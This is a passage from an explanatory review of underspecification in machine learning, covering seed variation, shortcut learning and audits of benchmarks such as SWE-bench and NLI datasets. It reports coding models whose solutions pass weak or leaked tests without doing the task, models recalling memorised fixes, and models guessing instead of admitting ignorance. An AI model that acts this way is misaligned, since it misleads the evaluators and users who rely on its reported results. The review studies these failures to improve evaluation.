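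Another experiment used hospital records from 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors would like such a model to rely on the patient's physiology rather than on hospital routine, which differs between hospitals and changes over time. But the records also reflect routine. Most patients have blood taken in the morning, so a sample taken in the middle of the night may mean that staff are already worried. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models, five seeds for each of three network designs. They then shifted the recorded times in the test data and deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the gaps between models widened. Two models of the same design, differing only in their seed, changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times. The team acknowledges that the stress test is imperfect, because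 kidney function does vary over the day and the deleted tests carried some medical information. The spread across all 15 models also reflects differences in design as well as seed.

D'Amour and colleagues also experimented with genetic risk scores, varying the choice of genetic variants instead of the random seed. These scores are simple linear models that predict a trait from many variants. Some variants are so strongly correlated that a researcher can keep one from each cluster and drop the rest, usually by following a standard rule. The team made 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye by choosing different representatives from the clusters. The scores did about equally well on British test subjects, but their performance varied far more on people the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. The standard rule did slightly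 better than random choice on the British subjects and no better on the others. So even when a model is simple enough for people to read, its performance on one population may not determine its performance on another.

### Stereotypes that vary with the seed

In their language experiments, D'Amour and colleagues used BERT, a model with 340 million parameters that many developers once adapted for their own products. They *pretrained* it five times, each time training it from scratch on the same general text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each of the five pretrained models 20 times, for a total of 100 models per task.

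One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. In the stress test, each model rated how similar "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking" each were to "a doctor is walking", and the team took the difference between the two ratings. The team repeated this for many professions and correlated the differences with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. A model that ignored gender would have a correlation near zero. Across the 100 models, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while agreement with human ratings on the held-out test stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

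A second task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Across seeds, the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and held-out accuracy from 96.0% to 96.5%. Earlier researchers had found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55 among entirely different types of system, so a new seed could change this measure of stereotyping about as much as a new system could. Held-out accuracy had little relation to the measure (a rank correlation of 0.08), so choosing the most accurate model would not have selected the least stereotyped one.

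Models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run tended to behave alike, especially on the pronoun task, which suggests that pretraining partly determined their behavior. But there were only five pretraining runs, and D'Amour and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind their significance tests probably don't hold, so they give the p-values only for a sense of scale.

They also fine-tuned the five models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and applied about a dozen stress tests involving features such as negation, spelling errors and numbers. Success on one test was usually a poor predictor of success on another, so anyone who hopes to fix a pipeline by stating expectations may need a separate test for each one. A stress-test result also applies only to the trained model that was tested, so a researcher who wants to credit a design or a training method has to test several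 models trained the same way.

### Forcing models to disagree

Retraining with new seeds can fail to reveal an ambiguity. When Teney and colleagues trained ordinary networks on their four-picture collages, all of them relied on the handwritten digit, regardless of their random starting parameters. Someone following the seed protocol would have seen near-perfect agreement and might have concluded that the problem had one solution, although it had at least four.

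Their own method, which penalises models trained together for relying on the same features, uses each model's *input gradient*, a list of how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input value. For models f₁ and f₂, the quantity to minimise is roughly

prediction error + λ₁ cos²(∇f₁, ∇f₂) + λ₂ ‖P(∇f) − ∇f‖².

The cosine term is zero when the two gradients are perpendicular, which means the models respond to unrelated changes. With this term alone, the models could reach zero trivially by each relying on a different isolated pixel. The last term discourages this by adding a penalty that grows with the part of a gradient that P removes. P keeps only the part that corresponds to ways in which natural pictures vary.

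Teney and colleagues evaluated the models on four test sets. In each set, only one of the four pictures still predicted the label. They took the best model for each test set and averaged the four accuracies. Ordinary training gave 62.5%, which corresponds to near-perfect accuracy on digits and chance accuracy on the other three. A version of the gradient penalty without the last term reached 71.9% with 1,024 models. With both terms, eight models reached 76.2%, and further fine-tuning and combining models raised this to 85.4%, close to the 85.5% from training directly on data like the test data.

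These figures depend on somebody already knowing which model to pick. Teney and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the best model for each test set, and they learned which variations were natural partly from unlabelled test pictures. Their method can show that a decision could be based on the digit, the truck or the coat, but a person still has to say which one the label was meant to describe.

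The same limitation applies to their results on Camelyon17, where a model must recognise tumours in tissue images from a hospital not in its training data. They retrained only the final layer of a trained network. Ordinary retraining gave 68.4% accuracy at the new hospital, with almost no variation between seeds. The best model from their method reached 82.5%. Selecting it required labelled images from that hospital, though fewer than 1,000 would probably have been enough. The best model for one new hospital was typically not the best for another.

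The gains on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, were mostly smaller. With three models, the best accuracy rose from 67.9% to 68.7% on yes-or-no questions and from 66.5% to 72.5% on questions with rare answers. With eight models, the gain on questions with rare answers was only about two and a half points over the three-model baseline.

### Does held-out accuracy predict accuracy after a shift?

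Developers could mostly ignore these results if models with better held-out scores also did better on new data, because choosing by held-out accuracy would then work well enough.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) provide the best evidence for this view in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each one's held-out accuracy against its accuracy on shifted data. They scaled both axes so that a gain from 98% to 99% covered more distance than a gain from 50% to 51%. The points often fell almost exactly on a line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models on one new version of a standard set of small photographs, and for 98.4% of the variation on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the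 same line.

Their theoretical explanation fits the random-feature networks from the theory of underspecification. If the data shift in a random direction independent of the model, nearly every linear classifier in high dimensions loses a predictable amount of accuracy, but this pattern can disappear if an adversary who knows the model chooses the direction.

Miller and colleagues' lines are also compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' experiments. D'Amour and colleagues studied only the differences between models with the same held-out score. A line can closely fit models that range from poor to excellent even if those differences matter. A line also describes average accuracy, so two models at the same point on it can fail on different pictures.

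Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. For animal photographs from new camera locations, the line accounted for only 54% of the variation among models without pretraining. The worst case was Camelyon17, where models with 95% held-out accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each design over ten training runs didn't remove the variation, so the seed cannot have been its only source.

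Held-out accuracy is a poor guide in these exceptions, and Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases in which higher held-out accuracy went with lower accuracy after a shift. ("ID" and "OOD" mean in-distribution and out-of-distribution.) They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the final layer of each with ten seeds, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, extra passes slightly raised held-out accuracy but lowered accuracy at the new hospital. They found inverse patterns to some extent on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

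They argue that earlier researchers missed the inverse pattern because of how they sampled their models. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes over the data and put all ten networks on one plot, the pattern vanished, leaving a vertical band of models with equal held-out accuracy. Some earlier researchers had also discarded every model without top held-out accuracy, which removed the models that could show a trade-off. The trade-off arises when a feature such as the background helps on the original data but misleads the model after the shift.

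The pattern on Camelyon17 was clear only when Teney and colleagues added models deliberately trained to differ, which few developers would produce by accident. Other methods had also beaten their best results on both kinds of accuracy, so the trade-off is not a fixed property of the data. Teney and colleagues admit they can't say how common such cases are. Their practical advice still seems right, since a developer usually can't tell in advance whether a shift will follow Miller and colleagues' line.

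Later work suggests the answer depends on which shift people test. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a moon-shaped curve instead of a line when the data contain a spurious correlation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks never change the correlations that would hurt a model, so good results on them are weak evidence about whether it relies on shortcuts.

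A line can also be a by-product of averaging. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched shifted test sets for groups of examples on which the usual trend broke down. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another, despite high average performance there. A search for exceptions tends to find some, so it matters that the groups were semantically coherent rather than arbitrary collections of hard cases. A good average is not enough for a hospital that expects a model to work for each kind of patient.

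### Does scale remove the problem?

The experiments with ResNet-50 and BERT are old, and both models are tiny by current standards. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned one larger image model, BiT, 30 times. Its developers had pretrained it on 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
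|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9% (0.11) | 86.2% (0.09) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

BiT was more accurate on every test, but its copies did not consistently vary less. The spread shrank for pixelation and more than doubled for contrast and ObjectNet. Individual predictions became more stable, with disagreement between two copies on ObjectNet falling from 51% to 25%. However, all the BiT copies shared one pretraining run, so these figures exclude any variation from repeating the pretraining.

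Studies of language models from 2025 and 2026 have repeated pretraining and found that broad averages usually vary little between runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly similar across seeds, apart from a few outlying runs. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports very little variation in held-out error across five runs of a 111-million-parameter model, except when the learning rate was so high that training became unstable.

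Models with similar error can still make different mistakes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes 300-million-parameter models whose held-out errors were very close, whether they differed in starting parameters, data order or both. Averaging the models' predictions still improved them, so the models must have made partly different mistakes, because averaging identical predictions changes nothing.

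*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the differences between retrained models directly, by comparing the probabilities they gave to each possible next word. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster in this last stage, while the smallest never converged again, which is the clearest evidence that scale helps retrained models agree. Models agreed sooner and more reliably on common words and on function words such as "the" than on rare words and words that carry the content of a sentence. Many of the things users care about, such as names and technical terms, presumably fall in the less stable group.

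Scores on individual tests can also vary when the average is steady. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers ran the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training three times, each time on different data. The average over ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the score on one common-sense test ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. The three versions shared the first nine-tenths of their training, so fully separate runs would probably differ more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among 1.3-billion-parameter models trained from eight seeds. The differences persisted when the researchers fixed the data order and varied only the starting parameters.

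Variation of this size can change a scientific conclusion. Some researchers train a language model briefly on an artificial language, such as sequences of nested brackets, before training it on ordinary text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested this with three seeds. The gain in average score across ordinary tasks was stable, between 1.7 and 1.9 points. The effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a team with a single run could have reported harm or benefit. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that the same set-up sometimes gained from the technique in one run and lost in another.

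Fine-tuning also produces the predictive multiplicity that statisticians had found in models of reoffending. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning language models with different seeds changed both their overall scores and their answers to individual questions. Researchers have rarely checked whether seeds also affect more complicated behaviour. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of human-like cognitive biases in language models, attributes this to the cost of fine-tuning large models repeatedly.

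Training is expensive, which limits all of this evidence. Models with one or two billion parameters are far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and even at that size researchers often pay for only one full run. The trend that Fehlauer and colleagues found may continue in much larger models, but these experiments cannot show that it does.

Agreement between copies would also not mean that they were doing what people wanted. In a Stanford HAI article, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises the assumption that training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use. Teney, Oh and colleagues explain that it might not, because more examples from a skewed source repeat the skew. A larger Waterbirds dataset collected in the same way would still have 95% of its waterbirds over water. If more data made every copy rely on the background equally, variation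 between seeds would disappear, but the copies would all mislabel the same birds.

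## Audits of benchmarks: what a high score was assumed to show

Nobody can observe an ability such as reasoning directly, so benchmark makers measure something a computer can count instead. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon (the ability), a task that stands in for it and a metric that scores the answers. In GSM8K, a popular school mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones.

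A benchmark's task and metric run as code, so its makers have to define both completely. The ability it is meant to measure, such as "reasoning", is defined much more loosely, and people attach expectations to it that the metric doesn't test. They expect a model that "reasons" well to still solve a problem when it is reworded or its numbers are larger. Bean and colleagues point out that exams taken without a calculator use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a score on such an exam doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

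"Reading comprehension", the label that Hullman and colleagues criticised, has a similar problem. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018), Kaushik and Lipton trained models on five reading benchmarks after removing either the passage or the question. On 14 of the 20 small tasks in one benchmark, models that never saw the question got more than half the answers right.

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for tests of traits, such as personality, that nobody can measure directly. Psychologists therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a test covers every important part of the trait, whether its scores predict behaviour elsewhere, and whether they agree with scores on tests of similar traits but not of unrelated ones.

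### Models that saw half of each question

Language inference was one of the first areas where researchers found that a popular benchmark lacked this kind of validity. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. The Stanford Natural Language Inference collection, released in 2015, has about 570,000 such pairs. To make them, paid workers read photo captions and wrote, for each one, a sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

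The name "natural language inference" leads people to expect that a model will compare the two sentences it is given, a premise and a hypothesis. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier using only the hypothesis. It chose the right label for 67% of the test pairs in the SNLI dataset, where always giving the most common label would have scored 34%. It scored a little over 50% on MultiNLI, a more varied successor to SNLI.

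The classifier was detecting the workers' writing habits. To write something false, workers often added a negative such as "nobody" or described the people in the photo as sleeping. To write something true, they tended to replace a specific word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The same habits appeared in both the training and test data, so testing on held-out data could not reveal them.

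Some models may not use an available shortcut. To check, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs that it got wrong. One of the best models of the time scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The hard pairs may be hard for other reasons too, so the gap probably overstates the use of the shortcut. But 72.7% is too high for a model that ignored the premise, so this model evidently compared the premise with the hypothesis to some extent, much as the first Waterbirds network made some use of the bird.

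Later tests checked specific expectations, such as that a model that has learned inference should not infer "the lawyer visited the doctor" from "the doctor visited the lawyer". In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI. Accuracy on such reversals ranged from 0% to 66% across the copies, while accuracy on held-out MultiNLI examples varied by little more than a percentage point.

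### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often the makers of language model benchmarks deal with such problems. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each.

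Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, with "harmlessness" a typical case. About 41% of all the papers therefore had a definition that specialists would widely accept. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the ability combined several others, which makes a single score hard to interpret.

Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. About 39% included questions chosen because the data were easy to get. Exact matching was the most common metric, used at least in part by 81.3% of benchmarks. Only 16.0% reported any measure of uncertainty or a statistical test when comparing models. Evidence that the benchmark measured what its name suggested was available for 53.4%.

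Bean and colleagues treat GSM8K as a fairly good example of a benchmark. Its makers said what they were testing, wrote new questions for it, and acknowledged that some of the difficulty lies in reading. Even so, models do noticeably worse on similar questions written later, probably because the originals were in their training data. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a valid test of school mathematics but are more doubtful about it as evidence of general logical reasoning.

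The review has several limits. Two experts who independently read a sample of 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review covers conference papers, so it misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It also mostly counts what authors wrote down, so the 46.6% of benchmarks presented without evidence of validity may still be valid.

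### Requirements hidden in the tests

Coding looks easier to measure, because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, came out in 2023. It contains problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects, along with the changes that fixed them. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. That change is then run against two sets of tests. The first set failed before the original fix and passed after it, and the second should pass both before and after. The model never sees the tests.

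The developers wrote many of these tests to check their own fix, without considering other possible fixes. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the problems with unfair tests. It had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which it called SWE-bench Verified. For a while, nearly every new model came with a score on it.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

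In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the original fix. One report was a request to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the report, so a working solution that gives the function any other name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't requested in the report. For example, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three faults in one change. The benchmark's makers copied the description of only one into the task, but the tests cover all three.

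The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked for its audit, which were ones a strong model kept failing. That amounts to 82 flawed problems, or at least 16.4% of the full 500, since nobody audited the rest in the same way. Even this minimum is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

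Models sometimes passed these unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the report. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. When OpenAI probed three models from different companies, each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. So a pass on an underspecified task may be evidence that the model has seen the answer.

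OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and more detailed instructions, but withdrew the recommendation about five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, in which an automated review found 200 broken (27.4%) and human engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some tests were again too strict, and some prompts again left out requirements. Other prompts were misleading, and some tests checked too little.

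The best models' pass rate on these tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the human engineers were right, only 65.9% of the tasks were sound and another 9.4% had tests that were mainly too lax, for a total of 75.3%. The best models must therefore have passed some tasks in which the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. The automated review's figures lead to the same conclusion. These passes could have come from good guesses, knowledge of the project's conventions or memory of the original fix, and the score doesn't show which.

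### What a reader can infer

No task description states everything. A developer who asks for a new button doesn't add that the old buttons should still work. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, try to define when such an omission makes a prompt underspecified. They call the behaviour that the author expects without stating it B<sub>A</sub>, and the part of it that a reader could infer B<sub>R</sub>. The prompt is underspecified when

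Δ = B<sub>A</sub> \ B<sub>R</sub>

contains anything, that is, when a reader can infer only part of the unstated behaviour its author intended. On this definition, the same prompt may be fully specified for someone who maintains the software and underspecified for a newcomer. That differs from calling a prompt underspecified whenever something is missing from it, and it suits a situation in which people routinely leave things out.

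Yao and colleagues use the models as readers because what a reader could have inferred from a prompt can't be observed directly. When the prompt doesn't state a requirement and the official tests don't check it, the researchers count it as inferable if at least half of the models meet it anyway. If most models skip it, the researchers attribute the failure to the prompt. They admit that this method is imperfect, because models may skip a clear requirement if they have learned that only tested behaviour earns a reward, or may all misread the prompt in the same way.

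One example from Yao and colleagues is a task about a text window that scrolls as new lines arrive. The prompt requires a flag, `is_following_end`, but doesn't define it. The flag could mean that the window is currently showing the last line, or that it will keep showing the last line as more text arrives. The two meanings differ only when automatic scrolling is off. The task author's solution uses the second meaning, and all 30 solutions that Yao and colleagues audited used the first. One more sentence in the prompt would have removed the ambiguity. By their criterion, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark whose makers wrote every task from scratch, have at least one ambiguity of this kind.

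In their main audit, Yao and colleagues look for the opposite fault, solutions that pass the tests without doing what the prompt asked. For each passing solution, an AI agent breaks the prompt into requirements and looks for any the solution may have missed. It then writes a test for each suspected failure. The test counts only if the benchmark's reference solution passes and the audited solution fails. A second agent checks that the prompt called for the tested behaviour. The audit covered 4,487 passing solutions, most of them by leading models of 2026.

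| Benchmark | Passing solutions | Refuted by the audit | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SkillsBench (part) | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (part) | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) | 50.6% → 33.2% |

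Some code passed the official tests but clearly failed to do what the task asked. One task was to make a music server store the locations of album artwork in its database. A model's code used a new database column but never created it, so the feature could not work. The official test only checked that the program had detected an image file called `cover.jpg`. In another task, a library catalogue had to report how many notes it had failed to move because of a conflict. The model's code reported one failure however many there were, and the official test contained only one conflict.

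The overall rate of 34.4% depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied 1,240 of the 1,545 refuted solutions. Without it, the rate is 18.6%. The audit also relies on a language model's reading of each prompt, which can greatly affect the result. In a reduced version of the audit, Yao and colleagues took tests written for a few solutions and ran them on all the others for the same task. This refuted 1,863 solutions on three of the benchmarks, but the full audit refuted only about half of them. They think this was mainly because the prompts were underspecified. Still, each refutation comes with a test that anyone can run to check it.

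Yao and colleagues assume that the official tests never require more than the prompt specifies, but OpenAI's audits show that they often do. The corrected success rates therefore exclude undeserved passes but still count undeserved failures. The true rates could be higher or lower than those in the table's last column.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A software project may not want a solution even if it does everything in the prompt. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests whether projects would want models' solutions. METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by five models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before,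 and accepted 68% of them.

METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for the maintainers' strictness. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the models' scores on the automated tests, and without the adjustment the gap was 35 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

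The models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. Only 68% of the changes that these projects had once accepted passed a second review, so maintainers are inconsistent in applying the expectation that "a maintainer would merge this".

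METR also had the maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. OpenAI found unfair tests in more than half of the problems it audited, but it audited only problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests should be concentrated. The two audits also measured different things, since a change can fail an unfair test and still be one that a maintainer would reject.

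### Hints that give the answer away

The obvious way to fix an underspecified task is to add detail. SWE-bench Pro includes requirements and descriptions of the functions to be written, which people added based on the original solution. Too much detail of this kind may give away part of what the benchmark was supposed to test.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) proposes a rule for revealing as little as possible to the programmer. A task gives a name only if the solution defines it and the tests use it, or the tests define it and the solution uses it, because working code that uses a different name can fail the tests. The programmer chooses all other names. For each name it gives, the task also includes what a programmer would find in the declaration, such as the file the name belongs in and the inputs it takes. On 131 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, following the rule meant revealing an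 average of 1.2 names per task, compared with 17.2 when the researchers imitated the benchmark's original approach.

They then gave one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, different amounts of help on 68 of the tasks.

| Added to the task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3% |
| Names | 22.1% |
| Full declarations | 29.4% |
| Names and descriptions of behaviour | 42.6% |
| Full declarations and descriptions of behaviour | 72.1% |

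The descriptions came from another language model that had read the original solution. For a function that picks a language setting, they included the exact system command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise. The rise from 10.3% to 29.4% could come from removing guesswork, but much of the further rise to 72.1% seems to come from help with the answer.

The evidence for that second step is weaker than the table suggests. Each figure comes from a single attempt at each task. In a separate comparison, the same model solved only 27.9% of tasks when given the declarations and both kinds of description in a different layout. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, solved 73.5% with declarations alone and 57.4% with the descriptions added. The paper warns against comparing results across the two layouts, but the 44-point difference between them is as large as the effect attributed to the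 descriptions.

The rule also covers only names. It would help a good solution that called `get_annotation` something else, but not with the mathematics library, where the description left out two of the three faults. Knowing a function's name doesn't tell anyone what else is wrong with it.

### Points for guessing

People also expect a model to admit when it doesn't know something, but most benchmarks discourage this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

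"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes hallucination at least in part to how benchmarks are scored. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess can only help. The paper examined ten prominent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its marking guide an honest refusal might still score lower than an answer with mistakes in it.

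Their proposal is to choose a confidence threshold t, tell the model what it is, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" scores zero. A model that has probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into p − t, so answering pays only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. For t = 0.75 it is 3 (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3).

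If a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 40, with a one-in-four chance of being right on each, it will get about 10 more right and 30 wrong.

| Threshold t | Penalty per wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual scoring) | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 60 |

Ideally the penalty would match the harm of a wrong answer, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this harm varies with the application and the user. They therefore state the threshold in the instructions, where everyone can see it, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. This is a clear case of an expectation that people had held for years without writing it into the score. Their argument about incentives doesn't settle whether stating a threshold would reduce made-up answers in practice.

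The testing firm Artificial Analysis already uses a penalty of this kind in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge. Each wrong answer cancels out a right one and refusals score zero, which corresponds to t = 0.5. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered the remaining 10%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. The lowest was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11%, which together with its net score implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 therefore beats Gemini 4 Carbon by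 nine points if wrong answers aren't penalized, but loses by eight if one point is deducted for each. If three points are deducted, Fable 5.1 scores about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45.

Some newer benchmarks include other expectations in the score. FrontierCode 2.0, which Artificial Analysis also runs, grades 132 coding tasks on whether a maintainer would merge the change. In Artificial Analysis's version of a test of legal work, a document gets no credit if it contains a serious fabrication, even if it meets every other criterion.

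### The defence of benchmarks as rankings

The discussion so far has treated benchmarks as attempts to measure an ability. The computer scientists Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht have argued that benchmarks can be useful without doing so. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Hardt holds that their main scientific product is a ranking of models. A score of 76% on ImageNet doesn't mean much by itself, but if a method that scores 76% also does better on other data than one that scores 70%, researchers have learned which to build on, even if they disagree about what "recognising an object" means.

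The best evidence comes from test sets that researchers rebuilt from scratch. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 test.

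Accuracy fell on the new test, but the order of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. This was evidence against what many people had suspected, that a decade of competition on the same test sets had produced models fitted to those particular pictures, because the newest models should then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues traced the drop largely to how they chose the pictures. When they kept only photographs that nearly all their human checkers had matched to the label, accuracy returned to about its old level. The models' scores, unlike their ranking, therefore depended on a detail of picture selection that few people would think of when they hear "ImageNet accuracy".

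Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) went further in *ImageNot*, building a dataset as large as ImageNet but with different categories and with noisy labels taken from the web. They trained well-known network designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. There is some evidence of stable rankings even in language inference, where the three models Gururangan and colleagues tested ranked in the same order on the full test set (84.7%, 85.8% and 86.5%) as on the hard pairs (69.4%, 71.3% and 72.7%).

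One reason rankings are easier to get right than scores is statistical. When two models are tested on the same examples, only those that exactly one model gets right affect the comparison. If these make up a share d of n examples, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(d/n). For two models with accuracy near 75% and unrelated mistakes, d would be about 37%, and the standard error on 10,000 pictures would be 0.6 percentage points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers d. If d is 10%, the standard error falls to 0.3 points.

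This defence is a real difficulty for the thesis of Hullman and colleagues. The designs that won on ImageNet were among the field's most important innovations, and their inventors developed them by pursuing accuracy on a fixed set of pictures, without having to state a new expectation. At the least, then, stating expectations is only one of several routes to better methods.

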